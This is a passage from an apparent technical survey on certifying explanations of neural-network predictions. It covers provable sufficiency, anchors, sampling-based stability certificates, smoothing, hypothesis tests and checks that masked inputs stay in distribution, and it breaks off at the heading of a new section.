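La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether anchors were sufficient. On film reviews, anchors for one kind of network had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% of them were provably sufficient. For another kind, the precision was 0.995 and none were sufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) likewise found that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and a similar method were sufficient. An anchor can have high precision without being sufficient because precision allows rare exceptions and sufficiency allows none. The two measures also covered different changes to the input, as precision was measured on replacements suggested by a language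 model. A user can still rely on an anchor for what usually happens, but not as a proof.

Size is one obstacle to using these methods on everyday language models, which are much larger than any of these networks. Golden's calculations covered models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as De Palma and colleagues' largest network and 3.5 million times as many as La Malfa and colleagues' largest. De Palma and colleagues' method also handles only feedforward networks with ReLUs, and they write that other architectures will first need better verifiers. A transformer's attention weights come from a softmax, which doesn't split into a few linear cases as a ReLU does. A language model also writes many words in sequence, so a developer would have to decide which part of its output must stay the same.

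### Why the problem is hard, and why some inputs are easy

Wu and colleagues note that checking a single property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known method can check every such property quickly, and one that could would also solve a huge family of logic puzzles quickly.

An example with yes-or-no inputs shows the connection. Suppose each input is a possible answer to a puzzle, and the network has one unit for each rule, active when the answer breaks that rule. The network returns 1 if no unit is active and 0 otherwise. To prove that an output of 0 stays 0 for every input, the verifier would have to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

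Finding the smallest sufficient set is generally even harder than proving that a given set is sufficient, because it also requires searching among possible sets. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* cites Barceló and others (2020), who studied the complexity of finding and checking such sets.

Checking sufficiency exactly is still hard if a few exceptions are allowed. Wu and colleagues cite work by Wäldchen and others on sets of features that keep the prediction the same with a stated probability. Computing that probability exactly requires counting the changes to the other features that overturn the prediction, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist. Estimating it from random samples takes much less computation.

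Sufficiency can be easier to prove for simpler models. For a decision tree, one can follow every path that agrees with the fixed features and check whether they all end in the same prediction, in time proportional to the size of the tree. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that exact methods are efficient for decision trees, but that the problem is NP-hard for models that combine many trees.

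These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular input is hard. In the example with two ReLUs, the verifier had to split the problem when $x$ could vary by 0.8. If $x$ can vary by only 0.4, the first bound is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which completes the proof without splitting. In Wu and colleagues' tests of their smallest networks, single checks took less than a tenth of a second on average. A developer can run the verifier with a time limit, without knowing in advance which inputs are easy. If it times out on some features, she still has a sufficient set.

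### Which changes should the domain include?

A common objection is that the domain contains inputs that would never occur. If a bank's domain lets age and length of credit history vary independently, the only counterexample might be a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The algorithm would then keep a feature that makes no difference to any real applicant.

This objection affects minimality but not sufficiency. If no input in a large domain overturns the prediction, no input in a smaller domain inside it does either. The explanation is still true of real applicants, although it may be longer than they need and, in high dimensions, too long to be useful. La Malfa and colleagues first tried a domain in which each word's vector could move a fixed distance in any direction. For one ten-word review, the smallest sufficient set was the whole review even when that distance was only 0.1.

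One response is to restrict the domain to small changes, as Wu and colleagues do. This makes the explanations smaller but can exclude the changes that users care about. Wu and colleagues introduce their method with a diagnosis model whose explanation includes only skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. A proof that covers only a 5% change in each pixel wouldn't rule out such a dependence on skin tone, because skin tones can differ by much more. The restricted domain can still contain unrealistic images, such as a photograph with a faint pattern that no camera would produce.

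La Malfa and colleagues' boxes of neighbouring words are closer to the changes that occur in real texts, though most points in a box don't correspond to any word. The choice of neighbours also limits what a proof covers. They trained the word vectors on the same sentiment task, which tends to place words with similar sentiment close together, so a proof might cover replacing "superb" with "excellent" but not with "dreadful".

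A developer could also use known facts to restrict the domain, such as the fact that nobody's credit history is longer than their life. This would remove the impossible applicant without limiting the other applicants to small changes. But it is hard to write down what makes a photograph or a sentence realistic.

### Training a classifier to decide from a few features

Where verification is too slow, one can train a new classifier that uses only a small part of the input. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) does this for images, building on an earlier design called the Merlin–Arthur classifier. A trained network first turns the image into scores for concepts that people can understand. A second network, Merlin, selects a few concepts to help a third, Arthur, identify the correct class. A fourth, Morgana, selects the same number of concepts to mislead Arthur. Arthur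 receives only the selected concepts, with no indication of which network chose them, and can abstain.

Morgana's role is to prevent Merlin and Arthur from using a private code. Suppose every photograph contains both grass and sky. Merlin could select "grass" for every dog and "sky" for every cat, and Arthur could learn to answer correctly from concepts unrelated to either animal. But Morgana could then select "sky" for a dog, and Arthur would answer "cat". To resist Morgana, Arthur has to rely on concepts that are evidence for the class no matter who selects them.

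Turan and colleagues measure success with two probabilities:

$$\text{completeness} = \Pr[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = \Pr[A(\hat S) \in \{y, \bot\}]$$

Here $A$ is Arthur's answer, $S$ and $\hat S$ are the concepts that Merlin and Morgana respectively select, $y$ is the correct class and $\bot$ means no answer. Soundness here means a measured success rate, not that a verifier never claims a false proof.

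If both probabilities are high enough, a theorem gives a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's selections. For one image and one class, the precision is the fraction of all images sharing its selected concepts that agree with it about belonging to that class. The theorem also assumes limits on how the features are correlated and on how much weaker Morgana is than Merlin. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot in general estimate either from data. They use the theory to motivate their design and do not measure the guaranteed precision in their experiments.

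Even with high precision, the selected concepts needn't be sufficient for the system's prediction. Arthur receives only those concepts, but Merlin's selection can depend on every concept in the input. Changing an unselected concept could therefore change the selection, which might change Arthur's answer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the data, so the selected concepts may carry little information about the class of a particular user's image. A proof of sufficiency, by contrast, applies to the individual input.

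## Certificates from random sampling around the input

A verifier can prove that no change to the features outside the explanation overturns the prediction, but some networks are too large for one. A developer can instead run the network on a random sample of those changes and calculate how common the ones that overturn the prediction could be. The number of runs depends on how accurate she wants the answer to be, not on the size of the network. Some of the changes she didn't try may still overturn the prediction.

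### Rules with a measured precision

An anchor is a rule with an estimate of its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the input being explained. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced an algorithm that searches for a rule whose precision is very likely to exceed a chosen threshold. The algorithm prefers rules with high coverage, the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

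An anchor specifies where the explanation applies, which LIME doesn't. The documentation for Alibi, a software library of explanation methods, gives the example of the word "not". In LIME's explanations, "not" may make one sentence more positive and another more negative, so the reader can't tell how it will affect a third. An anchor for a positive prediction would require both "not" and "bad", and one for a negative prediction would require both "not" and "good". In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, from anchors than from linear explanations.

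Yadav and colleagues' auditor needs about 740 samples to estimate the precision of a single fixed anchor rule. A search that keeps the best of many rules needs more samples per rule, because some rules will score well by luck. With 100 candidates, about 1,660 samples per rule give the same accuracy for all the estimates at once. The Alan Turing Institute lists this heavy sampling among the limitations of anchors. It adds that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges and may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

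Dasgupta and colleagues give two anchor rules for the same person in a census dataset, a 38-year-old farming or fishing worker whose income a model predicts to be at most \$50,000. The first rule requires only a low level of education. In the test data, 7,438 people satisfy it and 7,049 of them get the same prediction, so its precision is 95%. The second rule adds two conditions, no capital gains and a low value of "fnlwgt". Its precision is 98% (1,655 of 1,690 people), but its coverage is less than a quarter of the first rule's.

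"Fnlwgt" is a weight that statisticians use to scale the census sample up to the whole population, so we wouldn't expect it to explain a person's income. But a precise rule can include conditions that don't matter, because adding an irrelevant condition usually leaves the precision about the same.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues extend the idea of precision to other explanations with two measures. Let $x'$ be a random input from the population in which people will use the model. For an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$, consistency and sufficiency are

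$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr], \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr]$$

For example, a model might classify a photograph as savannah with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns other photographs that receive this same explanation, while sufficiency concerns all photographs that contain a zebra, even one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". An explanation with high sufficiency in this sense may have exceptions, unlike a provably sufficient set of features.

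| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Path through a decision tree, where the tree is the model | perfect | perfect |
| Anchor or highlighted words | varies | equal to the rule's precision |
| SHAP | perfect | not clearly defined |
| LIME | imperfect | not clearly defined |
| Gradient | imperfect, unless a constant is added to recover the output | not clearly defined |

Sufficiency is unclear for the last three because their scores don't determine which other inputs they apply to. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores add up to the output minus a fixed average, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output.

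However, perfect consistency is easy to achieve. Dasgupta and colleagues show that average consistency equals the probability of correctly guessing the model's prediction from the explanation alone, if each prediction is guessed as often as it occurs with that explanation. An explanation that only repeats the output would therefore score 100%. Adding the output to LIME's scores would also make LIME perfectly consistent, without making the scores more faithful.

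Estimating either measure from a sample of cases requires several inputs with matching explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated both measures on samples of 1,000 film reviews. When the explanation highlighted every word in a review, no explanation occurred twice, so both estimates were 0, although the true values were 1. For SHAP, the estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on six datasets, although the true value is also 1. Rounding the SHAP scores makes more explanations match. One kind of rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data, but only to 0.05 on data about the scribes of a medieval Bible.

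No estimator can solve this in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can, with probability 1, give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has perfect consistency and sufficiency and the other scores 0.5 on both.

### Adding features back at random

A developer who can run the model can test an explanation on altered versions of the input, without needing a second input that has the same explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for explanations that select a set of features, such as the 25% with the highest SHAP scores. The method masks all the other features and tests whether the prediction stays the same when some of them are unmasked. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle, and the model still recognised the turtle from those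 parts alone. When three more patches were unmasked, the prediction changed to "coral reef".

Let $\alpha$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature that the explanation selects, and let $x \odot \alpha$ be the input with the other features masked. The masks that add up to $r$ features to the explanation form the set

$$\Delta_r(\alpha) = \{\alpha' \in \{0,1\}^n : \alpha' \ge \alpha,\ |\alpha' - \alpha| \le r\}$$

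An explanation is hard stable with radius $r$ if the model makes the same prediction for every mask in this set. The stability rate is the share of masks for which it does:

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\bigl[f(x \odot \alpha') = f(x \odot \alpha)\bigr]$$

Jin and colleagues call a guarantee about this rate "soft stability". With 100 unselected features and $r = 3$, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 masks, and a fast model could process all of them. With $r = 10$, there are about 19 trillion.

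The estimate $\hat\tau_r$ is simply the share of $N$ random masks that leave the prediction unchanged. It is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this gives 150 masks. If the prediction never changes in the sample, a smaller number is enough to conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all the masks would change it:

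$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the same values, this gives 22 masks. If more than 10% of the masks changed the prediction, the chance of drawing 22 that all left it unchanged would be less than $0.9^{22}$, or about 9.8%. If 150 masks all leave it unchanged, the same formula limits the share of masks that change it to about 1.5%. Neither sample size depends on the number of features or on $r$.

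### What 22 successes leave open

Jin and colleagues describe the second bound as certifying hard stability, but it establishes something weaker, because after 22 successes about 16,700 of the 166,751 masks may still change the prediction. If only one mask did, the developer would need about 384,000 random draws to have a 90% chance of finding it. That is more than twice the number of masks, so testing every mask once would take less computation.

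A sample can miss simple exceptions. For example, one patch might change the prediction whenever it is visible. It would appear in only 4,951 of the masks, so the stability rate would still be 97%, and a sample of 22 masks would have a 52% chance of missing it. The developer could find this patch with certainty by adding each of the 100 features on its own, which takes 100 runs. Random samples rarely include these single-feature masks, because 97% of the masks add exactly three features and only 0.06% add exactly one.

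Jin and colleagues mention a helpful alternative, which is to calculate a separate rate for each number of added features and report the lowest. A developer could then test every addition of one feature and sample only the larger additions.

The definition also compares each prediction with the model's prediction on the selected features alone, not on the full input. If the model had classified the selected patches of the turtle photograph as a coral reef, and kept doing so as more patches were added, the explanation would have been stable for the wrong class. The developer therefore has to check that the model makes the same prediction on the selected features as on the full input.

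### A proved radius for a different model

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, prove hard stability with no exceptions, but only for a modified model. The modified model runs the original on many masked copies of the input, with each feature visible in a fraction $\lambda$ of the copies, and averages the class probabilities.

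The proof is short. With 64 copies and $\lambda = 1/4$, each feature is visible in 16 copies. Adding one feature to the explanation can affect the original model's output on only those 16, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most 1/4. For the prediction to change, the runner-up has to overtake the leading class. Each added feature can lower the leader by at most $\lambda$ and raise the runner-up by at most $\lambda$, so the prediction cannot change as long as the number of added features is below

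$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest averaged probabilities when only the selected features are available. If they are 0.90 and 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1/4, then the radius $r$ is 1.7, so adding any one feature is safe but adding two may not be. The gap between the probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. That limit is 2 features for $\lambda = 1/4$ and 4 for $\lambda = 1/8$. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the limit is below one feature, so there is no useful guarantee.

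This argument works for any classifier because it assumes only that the network's outputs are probabilities. It also requires few masked copies of the input. Masking each feature independently would require all $2^n$ masks for an exact average, but Xue and colleagues construct a set of 64 masks in which every feature is visible equally often.

The disadvantage is that the proof doesn't apply to the original model. If a bank makes its decisions with the original, a rejected applicant learns nothing certain about her rejection from a proof about the smoothed version. The bank could use the smoothed model instead, but each decision would take 64 runs on inputs with most of their features missing.

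Larger radii require even heavier masking. If an explanation selects 16 of a photograph's 64 patches, the ideal guarantee would be that the prediction stays the same however many of the other 48 are added. Xue and colleagues note that it is enough to prove that the prediction stays the same when up to 24 patches are added to the explanation and when up to 24 unselected patches are removed from the full photograph. By the formula, this requires a $\lambda$ of at most 1/48, so each copy of the full photograph would show at most 1.3 patches on average.

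### Results for photographs and tweets

Xue and colleagues tested their method on two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, and on RoBERTa, a language model that classified the sentiment of tweets. They first trained each model further on masked inputs so that it could handle missing features. They then calculated a proved radius for each of 2,000 inputs per model. For 250 inputs, they also searched for additions or removals that changed the prediction. The search suggested that predictions were often stable for changes to as many as half of the features, far beyond the proved radius. A search can miss a harmful change, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the proofs are very cautious.

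Accuracy fell as the masking became heavier. ResNet50 lost more than the other two models, which are both transformers. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but Jin and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, write of "severe performance trade-offs". The loss depends on the radius the user wants. Proving stability for three added features requires a $\lambda$ of at most 1/6, which hides at least five sixths of the input in an average copy.

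In their own experiments, Jin and colleagues used the same three models and a smaller network, ResNet18. They divided 2,000 photographs into 196 patches each, and used 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks. Each explanation consisted of the top quarter of the features, and the researchers estimated its stability rate from 150 masks. For photographs, they measured rates for up to 100 added patches. The sets selected by LIME and SHAP were more stable than those selected by two gradient-based methods, and all four methods did better than random selection. For tweets, the differences between the methods were less clear.

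Sampling certifies much larger radii than smoothing, and Jin and colleagues conclude that its certificates are stronger. However, the two kinds of certificate guarantee different things. Sampling bounds how common exceptions are for the original model, with some chance of error, while smoothing rules out exceptions only for the smoothed model.

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, particularly for the transformers. They also prove that smoothing multiplies the distance between 1 and a lower bound on this rate by $\lambda$, so a bound of 0.8 for the original model becomes 0.9 with $\lambda = 0.5$. Here too, the improved rate applies to the smoothed model.

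### Stability and the model's reasons

A high stability rate is evidence that the selected features are sufficient, but in a narrower sense than a verifier could prove. The test either shows the unselected features at their actual values or masks them, and never tries other values. For the bank's applicant whose income and payment record were enough, it would only hide or reveal her other answers, so it could not show whether worse answers would have led to a refusal. The test is also informative only if the model's response to a partly masked input is meaningful.

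Stability also doesn't show how the model uses the features. For all three complaint models, an explanation that selects both "late" and "refund" has a stability rate of 1, although each model combines the two words differently. If the explanation also selected "the", its rate would still be 1. The certificate therefore doesn't establish that the selected features are the model's reasons.

### Testing whether a feature made a difference

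One way to test whether a feature mattered is to replace it and leave the rest of the input unchanged. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) do this in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, using a statistical test that limits the number of features wrongly reported as important. For a set of features $S$, such as a word or a patch, they draw replacements from a distribution $Q(X_S \mid x_{-S})$ of plausible values given the rest of the input. The null hypothesis is that the model's score with the actual values tends to be no higher than its score with replacements.

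With $K$ replacements, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of replacements that score at least as high as the original}}{K+1}$$

If 2 of 99 replacements score at least as high, $p$ is 0.03. Testing many features will produce some low p-values by chance, so Burns and colleagues apply a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries in the list of important features. A limit of 20% applies to the average over many lists, so one user's list may have a much higher share of false entries. The correction is valid if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence.

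Generating many replacements for each patch of a photograph is slow, so they also propose a test that uses only one per feature. If a feature makes no difference, its original value is as likely to score below the replacement as above it. The number of large falls below the replacement's score therefore indicates how many of the large rises above it are due to chance. For a limit $\alpha$, the test reports features with a difference of at least $z$, where $z$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

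$$\frac{1 + \text{number of differences} \le -z}{\text{number of differences} \ge z} \le \alpha$$

The numerator is at least 1, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the test cannot report fewer than five features. This makes it unsuitable for a single photograph with four patches. Burns and colleagues pooled 222 hand-drawn patches from 50 photographs, and the test reported 72 of them as important to the image classifier Inception v3.

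The guarantee is also weak for such data. It holds at level $\alpha$ if the differences are independent, but differences for patches of the same photograph generally aren't. If only the photographs are independent, and each has at most $N$ patches, the proved limit is $N\alpha$. With 222 patches in 50 photographs, at least one photograph has five or more, so the limit is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

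Simulations with known answers were more encouraging. The false discovery rate exceeded the 20% limit in only one of 16 results, where it was 21.2%. The share of important features found varied widely. The slower test found 98% in one experiment with a neural network, but none in another with a discontinuous model and correlated features.

### What the replacements assume

Whether a feature counts as important depends on which values could replace it. Suppose a bank's model relies heavily on income, but the rest of the application determines an applicant's income almost exactly. Every plausible replacement is then close to her actual income and gives almost the same score, so the test will not identify income as important. This result is correct because the test measures whether her income has a surprising effect given everything else, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether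 the model uses income.

Redundant features cause a similar problem. One of the photographs shows two impalas, and LIME selected only the left one. Replacing that impala lowered the probability of "impala" from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307. These results show only that the left impala made little difference while the right one was present. They don't establish Burns and colleagues' suggestion that LIME identified a feature the model doesn't use. As with the complaint model that needs only one of its two words, testing one feature at a time can miss both, but replacing both together could detect them.

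An implausible replacement can also make an irrelevant feature look important. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. But the test also selected a patch of empty sky, because replacing it lowered the probability to 0.811. Burns and colleagues saw in the altered photograph that the program had filled the patch unrealistically. Collecting more samples from the same program would not have removed this error, because the model did respond to the altered patch. They suggest using a second model to filter out unrealistic replacements.

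## Checking that a masked input is one the model can handle

The patch of empty sky in Burns and colleagues' photograph looked important only because the program had filled it unrealistically. Masking words can cause the same error, because a text full of gaps may change the output just by being unlike the text the model was trained on. Deletion tests and stability rates depend on how the model responds to such texts. Patching may cause a similar problem by pushing activations outside their usual range.

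Burns and colleagues tried to make the replacements realistic. A developer can also train the model on masked texts so that it can handle them, and then test whether the training worked.

### What is wrong with a strange input

Hooker and others argued that if a model's accuracy falls after masking, we can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) don't find this argument sufficient. They reason that there is no ambiguity for one trained model, because replacing the words changed its output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

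Hase and colleagues argue that readers who see a word called "important" assume the model learned from its data to treat that word as evidence. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which stands for a missing word and never appeared in this training. The model's output for it therefore depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

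Suppose two such classifiers both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other 0.20. Masking "superb" then gives it an importance of 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Each score correctly measures the effect of masking on that model, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of what the model learned.

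Hase and colleagues address this by adding a masked copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words visible. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. On one of these datasets, it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

Training on masked texts also changed how well explanations scored. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would keep the model's confidence high. On average, the best sets they found gave the ordinary model 1.5 points more confidence than the full text did, but gave the model trained on masked texts 15.4 points less. They attribute this to fragments that push a model to extreme confidence being easier to find when the fragments are unfamiliar to it. If they are right, the ordinary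 model's excellent scores were partly an artefact of that unfamiliarity.

Realistic replacements did not do better in their experiments. When they filled the gaps with words from a language model and averaged the predictions, ordinary classifiers were often more than 10 points less accurate than with the best alternative. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that the filled texts were stranger, because a replacement can also change the correct label. If "superb" is missing from a review and the language model fills in "dull", the text is still normal but its correct label is different.

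### Training a classifier to expect gaps

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, turn this kind of training into a procedure that includes a test. They call the result an inherently faithfulness measurable model. Its design makes it possible to measure whether an explanation is faithful, but doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful.

Madsen and colleagues start from RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to predict masked words. That training masked only about 15% of the words, whereas a deletion test can mask up to 100%, and a model may lose its ability to handle the mask token when a developer later trains it for a specific task. They therefore mask half of the texts in every training batch. For each of these texts, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. They leave the other half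 complete so that the model still learns its ordinary task.

They tried this on 16 datasets, including film reviews, medical notes and questions about a passage. Average performance on complete texts didn't fall, although the average leaves out some training runs that failed. Most of the failures were on two artificial question-answering tasks, where up to three of five runs of the larger model were unstable. When they masked every training text instead of half of them, performance fell and failures were frequent.

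One simple check is to mask the whole text. Only its length remains, so a model that can handle masked inputs should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models with ordinary training did worse than that, while those trained on masked texts roughly matched it.

### A p-value for each masked text

Partly masked texts have no such baseline, because nobody knows how accurate the model should be on them. Madsen and colleagues instead look at the model's internal activations, using a test that Matan and others developed for images. The null hypothesis is that the masked text comes from the same distribution as the randomly masked texts used in training.

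To record the model's normal behaviour, Madsen and colleagues run it on held-out validation texts that they have masked at random in the same way. For each text, they record the highest value that each activation in each layer reaches. They then compare a new masked text with this record. If an activation is higher than in 99% of the validation texts, or lower than in 99% of them, its p-value is 0.01.

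A model has thousands of activations, so some will look unusual by chance. To allow for this, the test combines the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. With $N$ p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the combined value is

$$\min_i \frac{N}{i}\,p_{(i)}$$

For example, 0.01, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.04, because the smallest is multiplied by four. The test then compares each layer's result with the validation texts again and combines the layers into one number by a second method, Fisher's. The final p-value is the share of validation texts with a number at least as extreme, so a value of 0.02 means that 2% of the validation texts were at least as unusual as this one.

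Masking the words that an explanation picks out also differs from random masking, because it may leave unusual text behind. Madsen and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each explanation method, masking words in the order given by that method, and pooled the p-values over each test set. The models trained on masked texts consistently passed at the 5% level, except in a few cases with every word masked, while ordinary models often failed.

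### The deletion score

Madsen and colleagues measure faithfulness only after this check. They mask the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest, recompute the explanation for the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until every word is masked. Recomputing matters when words are redundant, as in the complaint model that needs only one of "late" and "refund", where masking one word makes the other decisive. An explanation method counts as faithful if masking the words it ranks highest lowers performance more than masking random words does.

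The table gives this difference for the smaller RoBERTa model, in percentage points averaged over all levels of masking. Leave-one-out scores each word by the effect of masking it alone. Beam search searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most.

| Explanation method | Film reviews | Yes-or-no questions | Artificial stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 4.1 | 28.5 |
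| Gradient times input | −3.7 | −1.3 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 9.6 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 26.3 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 21.2 | 41.1 |

On two of the three datasets, multiplying the gradient by the input did worse than choosing words at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plain gradient because it gives only the size of a word's effect here. The other four methods, in the versions shown, separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it, so they can push the model towards the opposite answer.

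The two methods that use masking did best overall, as expected, because the score also uses masking. Beam search even optimises the score itself. This is legitimate if the claim is only that masking these words in this order does the most damage. But beam search takes up to 100,000 runs for a text of 100 tokens, and Madsen and colleagues found it infeasible for their longest texts. They also claim that their training makes explanations more faithful, but they couldn't test this directly because they regard the score as invalid for a model without the training.

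All these figures are averages, but the procedure also works on a single text. A developer could mask the five words that an explanation ranks highest, check the p-value, and compare the fall in the predicted class's probability with the falls for 99 random sets of five words. If the explanation's words cause a larger fall than all 99 sets, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such sets would lower the probability as much. This result is a certificate for one input, but a modest one, because an explanation can outperform nearly all random choices and still miss the most important word.

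### What a high p-value leaves open

A low p-value is evidence that the masked text is out of distribution for the model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can prove an input is in distribution, so a high p-value means only that the test found no problem. They recommend checking repeatedly with different methods.

The test can miss a strange text because it treats activations separately before combining the results. An unusual combination of ordinary values may therefore pass, just as someone who is 190 cm tall and weighs 50 kg would pass separate checks of height and weight. The test also needs many validation texts to detect rare cases, and the smallest of the 16 datasets has only 50.

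Pooling also hides individual failures. If a test set contains 1,000 texts and only one is strange, Simes's method gives a pooled p-value below 0.05 only if that text's own p-value is below 0.00005. A user should therefore check the p-value of her own masked text rather than the dataset's pooled p-value.

The test can also raise false alarms. On a few datasets, it flagged completely masked texts even though the models performed as well on them as one could expect. Madsen and colleagues blame the test, because few of the validation texts were masked so heavily. Their explanation is plausible, but it trusts the models' performance over the test. They couldn't do the same for a partly masked text, because they wouldn't know how well a model should perform on it.

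The best defence of the check is that earlier deletion tests relied on the same assumption without checking it. The check also has some power, because it flagged many of the ordinary models. Passing it is therefore some evidence that masking is safe, but the developer can't use that to calculate the probability of error for one text without knowing how often the check misses a strange one.

### Agreement and validity

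In August 2026, a team at the company Guide Labs applied the same idea to a much larger model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful, for a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the actual change in the model's score for a token $y$ after an intervention, and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

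$$\lvert \Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y \rvert \le \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which requires that the model's training included such interventions or prepared it for them.

The two conditions, validity and agreement, distinguish failures that a deletion score combines. Replacing words with arbitrary symbols violates validity because the model never learned to handle such symbols. A gradient may violate agreement because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while the user wants to know what happens if a word is removed.

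The team's model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the larger RoBERTa. From the start of training, it learns to restore masked tokens in text where the share masked varies from none to all. One can explain an output by masking each input token in turn and recording how much the output's score falls.

The scores always predict the effect of masking a single token correctly, because each score is the measured change, but they can fail when two tokens are masked together. In the complaint model that needs only one of its two words, each word gets a score of 0. Adding the scores predicts no change from masking both, but the output falls from 1 to 0. The prediction would be wrong even if masking both words left an input the model can handle. A developer can test every pair in a 100-token text with 4,950 runs, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

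Steerling-8B can also explain an output by concepts, such as "sports" or a formal tone. The team labelled its training text with more than 33,000 of them. Just before the output, the model breaks its internal state into contributions from concepts and a remainder, which add up to the score:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder. If "sports" contributes 3 to a score of 5, removing that contribution leaves exactly 2. Agreement therefore holds with a tolerance of zero on every input, without sampling.

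The equation is exact, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the concepts, and it would still hold if the remainder accounted for nearly all of the prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues therefore also require the explanation to report the remainder and to account for a minimum share of the prediction. A concept's name can mislead too. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader checking for gender bias would see only "sports".

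Under their definition, validity depends on how the model was trained, not on the particular input. Training can include only a tiny fraction of the possible masks, so a model that handles most masks well may still respond oddly to one. A p-value for the individual masked text would therefore still be useful.

The developers report that such training reduces capability only slightly. They trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score came within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, the loss in capability from adding concepts didn't grow, and larger models passed more of their predictions through the concepts instead of the remainder. These are the developers' own results, but they are evidence against the assumption that such training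 must severely weaken a large model.

### A certificate for the retrained model

Like smoothing, masked training produces a new model, so none of these checks applies to the original. If a bank used the original model to refuse a loan, an explanation of the new model may be wrong about that decision.

Madsen and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because the developer has to plan for explanations before releasing the model. They reply that the bank should use the retrained model for its decisions. Earlier methods retrained a model only to evaluate explanations, so the model they measured was never the one in use. Here the bank can use the same model that is measured, and because retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, it has little reason to keep the old one. Training the smaller RoBERTa model on a single GPU took from 6 minutes to less than 7 hours per dataset, and the masking didn't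 add to the total time.

This reply is convincing for a small classifier that isn't yet in use, but weaker for the language models that most people use, which learn to predict the next token from complete text. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding masked tokens to that training, or telling a model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted, but they leave masking support for such models to future work. Steerling-8B shows that a model with 8 billion parameters can learn from masked text throughout its training, but it had to be trained from scratch.

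## Circuits that match the model on part of the input space

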